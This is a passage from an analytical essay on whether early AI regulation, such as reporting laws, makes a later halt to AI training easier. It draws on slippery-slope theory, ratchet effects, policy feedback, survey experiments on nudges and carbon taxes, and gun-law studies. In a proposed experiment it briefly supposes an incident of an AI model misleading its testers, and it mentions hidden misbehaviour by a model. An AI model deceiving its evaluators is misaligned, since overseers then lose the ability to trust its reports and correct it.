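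Volokh expects a law to change attitudes most when people have no strong opinions, trust the institution that made the law, and find the subject complicated enough to leave to experts. He expects little effect on people with a firm ideology, or when the public thinks the law was a favour to a special interest. AI is complicated and many people have not made up their minds about it, which makes the effect more likely. But the lesson people take depends on what the law contains. They might infer from a ban on peyote that peyote is dangerous, but an AI reporting law could lead them to think experts had judged advanced AI safe enough to build, as long as companies file reports. People may also misjudge a law's results. If crime falls after a new gun law for an unrelated reason, voters may credit the law and ask for more. A few quiet years after an AI law could instead persuade them that the law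 had worked and was enough.

Small changes can also pass because voters, reporters and legislators give them little attention. A ban on .50-calibre rifles affects very few people, so most defer to the institutions they normally trust, and anyone who fights it hard looks like a fanatic. A long series of such steps can add up to something the public would have rejected in a single vote. The effect disappears when people watch for small changes. Volokh points out that if some voters resent every tax rise, however small, a government may find it easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 percent in one fight than in ten. Inattention could explain how AI rules gradually accumulate, but it can't explain a halt to training, because everyone would notice such a large step from a reporting law.

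Some laws shift the balance of power by changing how many people belong to each group. Suppose half of all voters own guns, and 80 percent of owners but only 25 percent of non-owners oppose a handgun ban. The ban fails because 52.5 percent of voters oppose it. The legislature then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers, which existing owners tolerate because the rule doesn't affect them. Years later, only 40 percent of voters own guns. Opposition is now 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 25 = 47 percent, so the ban passes even though neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views. The effect is weaker if the remaining owners feel besieged and fight harder. A mild AI law would probably not help campaigners much in this way, because a reporting rule will not greatly reduce the number of people who work in AI, invest in it or rely on it.

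The last of the five mechanisms is political momentum. Legislators are unsure how powerful a lobby is, so they learn from its defeats. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill on gun purchases in May 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the National Rifle Association had lost its "stranglehold" on Congress. If his colleagues believed him, some who had feared the association might now vote for stricter bills. But that October the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to its crime bill, and the gun lobby celebrated its recovery. Winning can also make supporters relax. Volokh cites a history of Prohibition in which donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply once the ban took effect, partly because prominent supporters thought they had already won. He suggests that legislators can prevent momentum by passing a package in which each side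 gains something, so that neither looks like the loser.

For gun registration, the only routes Volokh found fairly plausible were those that make confiscation easier, practically and legally. He also accepted that registration could make confiscation less likely, by energising gun owners or by disappointing voters who had expected it to work. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he would not say for certain that registration had helped cause it. He had wanted to build the article on case studies but decided against it because it is hard to know whether the later law would have passed anyway.

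He also pointed out that fear of a slippery slope can defeat a law that most people consider sensible. If swing voters like A but fear B, they may vote against A. A credible guarantee against B solves this, which is why he thought a constitutional right to own guns could make moderate gun laws easier to pass. Supporters of AI laws face the same problem. If they say openly that a reporting law is a step towards a halt, moderates who oppose a halt have a reason to reject the law. Guaranteeing that no halt will follow makes the law easier to pass but removes most of its value as a precedent.

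### What crises leave behind

Volokh wrote mostly about ordinary votes in ordinary times, while the economic historian Robert Higgs studied emergencies. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs described a ratchet: the government takes on new powers during a war or depression and gives back only some of them afterwards, so state power "rarely returns to its original levels", as an article on the book in The American Conservative puts it. By conventional measures, the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute's summary of the book. Higgs cared less about the government's size than about its authority, meaning the range of decisions that officials could take out of private hands.

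Past interventions leave behind agencies, legal powers, experienced officials and a public that has seen the government act. During the First World War the government created the War Finance Corporation to lend money to essential industries. In 1932, during the Depression, it set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, modeled on the first, and Eugene Meyer, who had run the old corporation, became chairman of the new one. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks, citing a 1917 law on trading with enemies as his authority, and Congress approved the closure a few days later. In the expected-cost model, what earlier interventions leave behind reduces C, the cost of acting, because officials don't have to create an institution during a panic. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs credits the essential idea to the sociologist William Graham Sumner,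 who wrote a century earlier that a society cannot abandon an experiment whenever it chooses, because the experiment "enters into the life of the society".

In Higgs's account, President Grover Cleveland's government refused to take on a larger role in the economy during the severe depression of the 1890s, while in the 1930s the government's role expanded enormously. Between the two periods came wartime control, but also the federal income tax, the Federal Reserve and a generation of reformers who persuaded many Americans that government should manage the economy. Higgs himself treated ideology as a major cause. Because so much else changed, the comparison can't show how much the wartime agencies mattered.

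The main objection to the ratchet is that governments may have grown for reasons unrelated to crises. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its government came to spend a larger share of national income than the American government. Rising incomes, longer lives and wider voting rights could each explain steady growth, with crises affecting only its timing. The theory is also hard to separate from Higgs's politics. He treated government control as an intrusion into a private economy, but laws on property and contracts had always shaped that economy. The amount of growth he found therefore depended partly on what he counted as government.

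Even if Higgs was right, his theory supports only part of the claim about early AI laws. His ratchet begins with drastic emergency powers, so it suggests that one halt to AI training would make a second easier, but it implies much less about a modest law passed outside a crisis. The institutions and expertise left over from an emergency can also be used to expand AI as well as restrict it. Later reformers copied wartime agencies that had been set up to increase factory output, and a government that responded to an AI crisis by building its own data centres would leave behind officials and contractors who knew how to build more.

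### Laws that create supporters and enemies

*Policy feedback* refers to the ways an existing law changes later politics. The political scientist Paul Pierson sorted these effects into two kinds in his 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause*. First, laws distribute resources and incentives, so people organise to defend what they have received. For example, pensions turn retired people into a voting bloc, and an agency gives its staff a reason to want a bigger agency. Second, laws carry information and meaning, and officials and citizens learn from them what government can do well and which problems are its responsibility.

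Pierson recognised that feedback can also hinder a policy's expansion. He discussed the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work on the pensions that the United States paid to Civil War veterans. By the early twentieth century these had become a generous and widespread benefit for old men, and politicians had used them to reward supporters. Skocpol argued that they made pensions for everybody harder to introduce, because middle-class reformers had watched the corruption and concluded that they could not trust American politicians with a large welfare programme. A badly run AI agency could similarly make people unwilling to trust the government with larger programmes on AI risk.

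A law's effect also depends on what its new supporters want. A law that requires outside audits creates a market for auditors, who then have good reason to lobby for more audits but no reason to lobby for a halt, which would leave them with few new models to audit. The same applies to the compliance departments of AI companies and perhaps to regulators whose job is to review new models. This feedback could make inspections permanent and steadily stricter while increasing K, the political resistance to stopping development altogether.

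In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways a law can lose support over time. It may impose losses that organised groups had not foreseen, turning those groups against it. Politicians who want to replace it may draw voters' attention to its costs, which works because people generally feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Or more alternatives may emerge, so that people who once saw no better option now see one.

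Whether a weak law's failure makes a strong one easier or harder to pass depends on what replaces the weak law. If companies publish empty safety plans and one of them then causes an accident, the failure discredits self-reporting and gives legislators a reason to try something stricter. If the law burdens small companies without catching any problems, voters may conclude that AI regulation in general is a waste of money. Whoever has a worked-out alternative ready when the law fails has a large advantage, like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

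### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien proposed a simpler account of public demand in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), which he and Stuart Soroka later extended to Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). People have some preferred level of policy, P*, and the government supplies a level P. When surveys ask whether the government is doing too little or too much, the answers reflect the difference:

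R = P* − P

The public's demand for more, R, falls as P rises, just as a thermostat turns off the heat when a room warms up.

Defence spending shows the pattern. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, most Americans told pollsters that the country spent too little on defence. A military build-up followed under President Ronald Reagan, and within a few years only a small minority still wanted more. Fear of the Soviet Union might also have changed, which would have moved the level of spending people wanted (P*) rather than the actual level (P). Wlezien therefore included a measure of how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. Dislike raised the demand for defence spending, and higher spending reduced that demand.

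For AI, suppose the public would like regulation at level 10 and has level 2, so R is 8. A reporting law raises P to 4, and R drops to 6. This *substitution* is harmless, because the public still wants to end up at 10 and has received part of it. Newsom's false sense of security arises if people think the law does more than it does. If they believe P is 9, they will ask for only one more point when the true gap is still 6. The law or the reports it produces may also convince people that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. If P* rises to 13, R becomes 9, and demand is higher than before the law passed. The thermostat is therefore compatible with Volokh's point about attitudes, since a law can satisfy some existing demand while creating new demand. The net effect depends on which is larger.

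In the thermostatic model, people adjust their demand for policy only if they notice what the government has done. Soroka and Wlezien found that the public responds most clearly in areas that people care about and follow, such as defence and health. Few voters will hear of a law that makes a handful of companies file safety documents, so such a law would probably do little to reduce public demand for further action. Complacency among legislators and officials seems a more realistic worry, because they know which laws have passed.

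### Friction and the size of changes

Government policy mostly changes little, with occasional large shifts. Baumgartner (2000) argued for studying the routine periods and the shifts together, although scholars had often treated them as unrelated. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), he and Bryan Jones attributed the pattern to friction. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, so they ignore most signals until the signals become very strong. Even then, a proposal has to get past committees, two chambers of Congress, the president and the courts. Pressure builds with no visible effect until it exceeds the resistance, and the government then makes a large, sudden correction.

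Suppose the pressure for AI regulation grows by 1 point a year, and each policy change relieves all of it. A government with high friction acts only when pressure reaches 10, while one with lower friction acts when it reaches 2.

| | Acts at 10 | Acts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between changes | 10 years | 2 years |
| Size of each change | 10 | 2 |
| Total change in a decade | 10 | 10 |
| Average unrelieved pressure | 5 | 1 |

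Both governments do the same amount in the long run, but the quicker one acts earlier and in smaller steps. An early law that makes a government more responsive could therefore also make its responses milder. If an AI disaster adds 8 points at the end of the ninth year, the slow government already has 9 points stored up and makes a change of 17. The quick one used up its points a year earlier, so it has only 1 stored up and makes a change of 9. If a halt to training requires a change of 12 or more, only the slow government orders one.

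This is awkward for people who value early laws because they expect them to make a halt easier. But the trigger in the example applies to every policy change, while the threshold in the expected-cost model applies only to large-scale responses. An early law could lower the trigger for minor adjustments without changing the threshold for a halt. It could also lower both if it created an agency with the power to stop training runs as well as revise reporting forms. Jones and Baumgartner's theory is about friction in general and doesn't settle which effect a particular law would have.

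Their best-known evidence comes from budgets. They calculated how much annual federal spending authority, corrected for inflation, changed from year to year in each of several dozen categories since the late 1940s. Most changes were tiny, and compared with a bell curve, there were fewer moderate changes and many more very large ones. We would expect a bell curve if the government weighed many independent pressures and responded to each in proportion. Working with colleagues, they later found the same pattern in the budgets of several other countries.

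Friction is not the only possible cause of this shape. The events that governments respond to may themselves be mostly minor, with a few enormous ones such as wars. Pooling steady programmes with volatile ones can also produce a tall peak and fat tails, even if each programme follows a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner partly addressed this by comparing different stages of American politics. They found that the extremes were mildest in elections and news coverage, where acting is relatively easy, and greatest in budgets, which face many more obstacles. This fits friction better than it fits extreme events, which should affect news coverage at least as much as budgets. But the comparison is between different kinds of decision, so it doesn't show what happens when one government passes a law that lowers its own friction.

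The theory also assumes that a government always gets another chance to act. In the budget data, a slow government corrects late, overshoots, and adjusts again a few years later. If one AI catastrophe may be final, when a government regulates matters far more than how much it regulates in the long run. Suppose each point of unrelieved pressure stands for real, unaddressed danger and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a final catastrophe. The slow government then faces an average risk of about 5 percent a year, or roughly 40 percent over the decade. The quick one faces about 1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent in total, although both pass the same amount of regulation.

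That result depends on each small step removing its share of the danger. A new reporting form, for example, may relieve political pressure by satisfying worried voters without making any model safer. If nothing short of a halt would remove the danger, the quick government keeps relieving the pressure every two years while the danger grows, so the pressure never builds up enough for it to order the halt.

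## Experiments on whether a small step raises support for a larger one

The theories disagree partly about how people react to a strict proposal after seeing a mild one. Psychologists can test this by showing the mild proposal to a randomly chosen group and then presenting the strict one to everyone. Because the groups are random, rising public worry can't explain a difference between them, though it can explain why one real law follows another. However, most of these experiments concern small favours or climate policy, and none of the participants was actually passing a law.

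### A small favour before a large one

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. They asked women in Palo Alto, California, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list all the household products. Of the 36 women who had no earlier contact, 22 percent agreed, compared with 53 percent of another 36 whom a caller had asked a few questions about soap three days earlier.

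In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, badly lettered sign saying "Drive Carefully" in the front yard. Only 17 percent of people with no earlier contact agreed. Agreement rose to 76 percent among those whom a different visitor had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. It was 47 percent among those first asked to sign a petition to keep California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving. They suggested that people who had done a small good deed began to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Legislators who vote for a reporting law might likewise begin to see themselves as people who regulate AI.

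Later researchers found much weaker effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of experiments in 1983 and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between the first request and later agreement at 0.17 even under the best conditions. That is roughly equivalent to 58 percent of people agreeing after a first request and 42 percent agreeing without one. By comparison, the groups with the highest and lowest agreement in the sign experiment, which had about 25 people each, imply a correlation of about 0.6.

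*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of the original study in Ukraine and Poland. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013. According to the paper, no one has since obtained an effect as large as the original.

The effect also depends on why people agreed to the first request. Dillard and colleagues found that the request had to serve a good cause and that offering an incentive for the first favour changed the effect. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a paper on blood donation, explains that people feel committed by a small act only if they were free to refuse and had no outside reason to do it. Legislators often have outside reasons, such as pressure from their party or a promise of help with another bill. A legislator who voted for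 an AI law as part of a deal has little reason to conclude that they believe in regulating AI.

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists six psychological processes that a first request may set off. They include both a wish to be consistent and reactance, the resentment people feel when someone pushes them. The balance between them can differ from person to person. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) describes a reversed effect, in which people who care little about consistency become less willing to help after helping once.

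This research has almost no bearing on voters, because they aren't agreeing to a request when a legislature passes a law. It applies better to legislators, but the people the experimenters telephoned weren't legislators.

### A mild policy beside a strict one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came closer to the question about laws in six experiments published in 2019. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a *nudge*, a measure that steers people without bans or charges. The government would require electricity companies to enrol customers in a green energy plan, which the customers could leave. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could pass the tax or do nothing, while others could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, the researchers instead varied which policy participants decided on first.

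| Comparison | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, with the same description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax would cost people | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
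| Order of decisions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

People could choose both policies, but support for the tax still fell in every comparison except the one with the pension nudge. The two drops in the replication were too small to be statistically significant on their own. When the climate experiments were pooled, the drop was 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points for a policy that half of people support.

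The green nudge reduced support for the carbon tax, but automatic enrolment in a pension plan had no effect, which suggests that the cause was not a general dislike of passing two policies at once. A mild measure therefore seems to reduce support for a strict one only if people think both deal with the same problem. This is some evidence for Kingdon's idea that a law can close the policy window on its own subject without closing it on others.

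By varying the order, the researchers came close to running a foot-in-the-door experiment with policies in place of favours. About 84 percent of the people who decided on the nudge first approved it, but this group was then much less willing to approve the tax than people who had considered the tax first. Approving the small step therefore went with less support for the large one, the opposite of what Freedman and Fraser found. The order made no difference to support for the nudge, which suggests that people were not just tired of approving things.

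The policy graduates were the participants most like real officials. More than half of all the graduates who took part said they had held a job that influenced public policy, and the effect also appeared among them. They were no better than the public at judging the two measures. On average, they rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the carbon tax, although economists generally expect the tax to cut emissions far more.

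The last experiment tested whether that mistake was responsible. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people decided on it first and 60 percent when they decided on the nudge first. It rose back to 72 percent when the researchers told people, before they decided, that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73 percent when they told people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

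In the expected-cost model introduced earlier, the first message corrects people's estimate of r, the share of the harm that the strict policy would still avert, and the second reduces the cost of acting. The experiments therefore give some support to Governor Newsom's worry about a false sense of security. They also give some support to a simple remedy, which is for whoever passes a weak AI law to say plainly how little it does, though politicians who want credit for the law have an obvious reason not to.

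### Reminders of what people already do

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), Seth Werfel tested whether private action reduces support for public action. He had people in Japan complete a checklist of ways they saved energy. They became less willing to support a higher carbon tax, which Werfel attributes to a feeling that enough progress had already been made.

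*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022) found something similar in New Zealand. The sample was 1,846 owners of small rural properties, according to Landcare Research, a research institute there. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for farming than those who did not. Their support for policies to protect wildlife fell less, which again suggests that displacement is strongest within a single issue.

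The nearest parallel in AI is a company's voluntary promise, not a law. If people hear that the leading companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, they may see less need for the government to require it. However, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs would fall on individuals instead of industry. Most of the immediate cost of a halt to AI training would fall on a few companies, so the climate experiments may exaggerate how readily the public would accept a weak AI law instead of a halt. Legislators who hope for investment in their districts might see those costs differently.

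Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, proposed that mild measures compete with strict ones for attention. In two experiments with 1,800 people, some participants read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. The first group proposed more policies aimed at individuals and held individuals more responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates people than to one that seeks structural reform. The donations are useful evidence because most of the other studies recorded only opinions.

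In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in other countries and could not confirm it. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight changes in personal behaviour and two government measures, others saw the reverse, and the rest saw five of each. The second experiment, a harder test, divided 624 Australian adults into groups that saw only personal measures, saw only government measures or took a science quiz. The measures people saw made no significant difference to their support for government policy, the need they saw for large changes or how much responsibility they gave the government.

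The second experiment found no significant effect, though with about 200 people in each group it had roughly an 85 percent chance of detecting one as large as the 0.30 standard deviations in the 2019 experiments. It could easily have missed an effect a third of that size. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the participants in *Costly Distractions* may have proposed policies like those they had just read about because the task prompted them to. Americans may also be more inclined than Iranians or Australians to treat the two kinds of policy as rivals.

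A simpler explanation for the differing results is that participants were given different tasks. The Iranians and Australians rated a list of measures, whereas the Americans in the 2019 experiments had to decide whether to pass a particular mild policy and a particular strict one. Hearing that mild measures exist may do little to reduce support for strict ones, while deciding on a mild measure may give people an excuse to avoid a painful choice. A legislature that has just passed an AI law is in a similar position to the Americans. Most voters resemble neither group, because they respond only to laws they notice, as in the thermostat model, whereas researchers show the policy to everyone in an experiment.

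### Earlier measures and support for stricter ones

Some climate researchers think governments can use mild policies to prepare people for strict ones, an approach they call *policy sequencing*. For example, a government might first subsidise clean technology, which creates satisfied customers and new industries, and then raise carbon prices. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss voters taken just before a referendum on a climate law in June 2021. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies whose features vary at random.

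Voters who thought that earlier rewards for low-carbon behaviour had worked were more supportive of higher carbon prices. Support was also higher in places with more charging stations for electric cars, at least for carbon prices in the same sector. The link between good opinions of earlier policies and support for higher carbon prices was strongest among conservatives and people who did not see climate change as pressing, the people a government most needs to persuade. Swiss voters still narrowly rejected the law.

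The experiment randomized the design of the carbon price, but not people's opinions of earlier policies or whether they lived near a charging station. Someone who likes climate policy will probably approve of both the old measures and the new ones, so the correlation could exist even if the old measures persuaded nobody. The theory also fits AI reporting laws poorly, because a safety document filed with a state agency gives voters nothing comparable to a charging station they can use.

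In *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, Goerg, Pondorfer and Stöhr (2023) asked 15,000 Germans twice about European Union climate policy. Some first considered a plan to cut emissions by 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, then one to cut them by 55 percent. Others first considered a carbon price that stayed at €55 a ton, then one that rose to €80, €105 or €130. The researchers showed a control group the milder plan both times to separate the effect of a stricter policy from the effect of repeating the question. Support fell when the policy became stricter, and it fell more when the description focused on the price.

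People liked the strict plan less than the mild one, but this doesn't show that a mild first step makes people reject a second. Everyone saw the mild plan first, and measuring its effect would have required a group that saw only the strict plan. Seeing the mild plan could have made people somewhat more willing to accept the strict one, even if they still liked it less.

How openly a government announces the later steps may matter too. *Constant carbon pricing increases support for climate action* (2020) found that people prefer a steady carbon cost to one that gradually rises, even if the average is the same. The paper attributes this to a preference for keeping spending even from year to year, which has no obvious equivalent in a halt to AI training. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, advises presenting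 small actions as steps towards a larger goal. If campaigners for AI laws did the same, they might protect support for a halt among people who already want one, but they would also alarm moderates who like the first law and fear the next. Volokh identified the same problem with gun laws.

### What an experiment on AI laws would need

Experiments on AI have so far focused on what people fear. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That counts against the idea that concern about one AI problem reduces concern about another. The experiments did not test whether one AI law reduces support for another,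 and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers tell some participants about an existing AI law and then measure support for a halt.

The closest thing to evidence that a small step raises support for a larger one is a survey Volokh cited, in which support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose when people heard that Congress had already enacted them. But respondents were judging the policy Congress had passed, not a stricter one. A law can gain acceptance in this way while people become less interested in going further.

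A proper test would randomly assign both what people read about the law and how serious an AI incident they read about next. One group would read an accurate account of California's rules for frontier developers, another would read an unrelated text of the same length, and a third would read the account plus a sentence saying that the rules do not let the state stop a company from training a model. The incidents might range from a model misleading its testers to one cutting off a city's electricity. Participants would then say whether the government should halt large training runs. They would also answer separate questions about licensing and about spending public money to build AI faster, because an incident could raise support for either.

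The threshold is then the severity at which half of a group wants a halt. Suppose that among people who read nothing about the law, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent want a halt at severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their threshold is level 3. If reading about the law adds 5 points at every level, the threshold falls to 2.5, and if it subtracts 5 points, the threshold rises to 3.5. The group with the added sentence would show whether any loss of support came from overestimating the law. Some people may take the law itself as a sign of danger, so researchers should also ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Otherwise they could not distinguish a lower threshold from greater fear.

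This experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference near the middle of the scale. The expected-cost model also predicts that an early law matters more after a moderate incident than after a disaster. Testing whether the law's effect differs by 5 points between the two cases would take four groups of about 3,140, or more than 12,500 people. Researchers should also question the same people again after a few weeks. The carbon tax experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read about the nudge, but years may separate one AI law from the next.

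Even a clear result would cover only part of the threshold. If a weak law reduced public support for strict rules from 75 percent to 65, a large majority would still want them, and whatever was stopping the government before would probably still be stopping it. A survey of voters would not show whether companies hire more lobbyists after the first law or whether a committee chair refuses to schedule a second. Researchers could give the same questions to legislators' staff, who know which laws exist and which groups would fight a new one, although there may be too few staff for groups of 1,570. No questionnaire can measure how much easier a halt would be to carry out if an agency already employed inspectors who knew where the chips were.

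## Statistical studies of how policy windows open and close

Researchers study how legislatures respond to real disasters by counting bills introduced, hearings held, laws passed and news stories about the problem before and after an event. Surveys can't show this behavior. Because the numbers may have been rising anyway, researchers also compare the change with the change in places where the event didn't happen. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose legislators in one state introduce 10 AI bills in the year before a serious incident there and 16 in the year after, while in similar states with no incident the number rises from 10 to 13. The incident then accounts for about 3 of the 6 extra bills, provided that the first state would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

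The conclusions researchers can draw depend heavily on whether they count bills or enacted laws. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so a rise in bills shows mainly that a policy window has opened. Enacted laws show whether policy changed, but researchers still have to read them to find out whether they tightened or relaxed the rules.

### Which events move the agenda

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and he attributed the end of the deadlock to public outrage at the visible damage. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident did little visible damage, occurred in a field where the two sides were already far apart, and led to fewer concrete changes. Hidden misbehaviour by an AI model is more like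 the Three Mile Island accident than the oil spill.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. In *Lessons of Disaster*, he identified the conditions under which attention leads to new policy: media coverage, a problem that matters to much of the public, groups that campaign on it and existing policy ideas.

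One American law on natural hazards fairly clearly served as a model for another. Congress set up an earthquake programme in 1977, partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971. In 2004, the bill that renewed this programme also created a windstorm programme patterned on it. The earlier law gave legislators a design to copy and a bill to attach the new programme to, but 27 years passed before they used them.

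The earthquake programme may also have helped keep earthquakes in the news between disasters. Birkland counted *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002 and found that 210 of 345 stories about earthquakes appeared when there was no earthquake to report, compared with only 13 of 376 for hurricanes. A research programme produces findings that reporters can write about in years without a disaster. But earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, cannot be tracked for days before they arrive, so even without a programme, the future risk would often be all there is to write about them.

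An existing programme can also lose priority after an unrelated crisis. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Supporters gave it some of the credit when an earthquake did relatively little damage in Seattle in 2001. But the Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because no law required it and few local officials fought for it. After the September 11 attacks, FEMA became a small part of the new Department of Homeland Security, and preparation for natural disasters suffered. An AI agency could lose its staff and purpose in the same way after a war or a financial crisis.

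These are histories of particular fields, so they can't show how Congress would have reacted to the same disasters without the earlier programmes.

### More bills, but not stricter laws

The most careful measurement of a policy window comes from a study of American gun laws. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 enacted gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They also used police records, press reports and earlier databases to list 169 mass shootings. Each shooting killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or romantic partners of the killer, and had no connection to gangs, drugs or other crime.

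The researchers hired eight people to judge from summaries whether each law tightened or loosened gun control. Two people read each summary, without being told the state, the year or which party was in power. The two readers agreed only about half the time, so the researchers analysed the direction of change using the 37 percent of laws that both readers said tightened gun control or both said loosened it. The readers' labels for those laws matched the researchers' own judgement more than 90 percent of the time.

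The statistical model compared states that had just had a mass shooting with all the others:

expected bills = exp(state + year + state trend + β × shooting in the previous year)

The state term accounts for states that always introduce many gun bills, the year term accounts for changes across the whole country, and the trend accounts for gradual change within a state. The full model also controlled for economic, demographic and political conditions. The estimate of β was 0.143. Since exp(0.143) is about 1.15, a shooting raised the number of bills by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state.

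The rise in gun bills after shootings is evidence that shootings cause it only if their timing is unrelated to whatever else drives gun bills. Luca and colleagues checked 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted where shootings happened. Higher unemployment was associated with fewer gun bills, so it couldn't explain the rise. They also assigned invented shootings to states at random and found no effect. Leaving out any single state changed the results very little.

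Each additional death in a mass shooting brought about 2.3 percent more gun bills. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but they drew a disproportionate response. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting produced as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. News coverage probably explains part of this difference. Each additional hour of gun-related evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills, but shootings with the most deaths also got the most coverage, so their effects are hard to separate.

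The direction of the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7%, not significant |
| Laws loosening gun control | +115% | No significant change |
| Laws tightening gun control | No significant change | No significant change |

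In Republican states, legislators used the window after a mass shooting to loosen gun laws, the opposite of what most gun-control campaigners expect. Luca and colleagues suggest that a party in power uses the attention to act on an issue its voters already trust it with. Florida, for instance, passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. After a shooting at another school, Texas expanded an existing programme that trained teachers to carry weapons. The programme gave legislators something ready to expand, as supporters of early AI laws hope those laws will, but expanding it increased access to guns. An AI incident could likewise lead a government to expand its subsidies for data centres.

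The doubling amounts to a small number of extra laws, because the average state enacted only about one clearly loosening law every four years. The figures for tightening laws are imprecise, ranging from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 16 percent, so there could be a modest effect in either direction. When a shooting killed ten or more people, tightening laws did increase significantly under both parties. That result rests on only 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year, but it fits the idea that a large enough shock can overcome resistance that a smaller one cannot.

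A lack of public demand doesn't seem to explain why stricter laws were so rare. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) tracked daily internet searches, nearly 20 million Twitter posts, petition signatures and political donations. Widely reported shootings led to surges in searches and discussion on both sides, but only the gun-control side gained signatures and donations. Shootings with little national coverage mostly had no effect. Supporters of stricter laws did act, then, though Luca and colleagues point out that their groups were much smaller and less well organised than the National Rifle Association.

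Talk of new rules can also make people hurry to do what the rules would restrict. *Online interest regarding violent attacks, gun control, and gun purchase* found that a rise in Google searches about attacks led to more searches about gun control, which in turn led to a lasting rise in searches about buying guns. AI companies that expected a halt might similarly rush to finish their largest training runs, although a government can watch a few companies much more easily than millions of gun buyers.

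Luca and colleagues ran a version of their model in which a state's past gun legislation could affect how much it introduced now, and found no substantial effect beyond the state's usual level. This suggests that passing gun laws doesn't by itself generate more of them, but it doesn't show whether states with, say, a licensing system responded differently to a shooting than states without one. They also checked whether the effect of a shooting varied with how common guns were in a state, and found no significant difference. Nobody seems to have run the same test with earlier gun laws in place of gun ownership.

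### How long people pay attention

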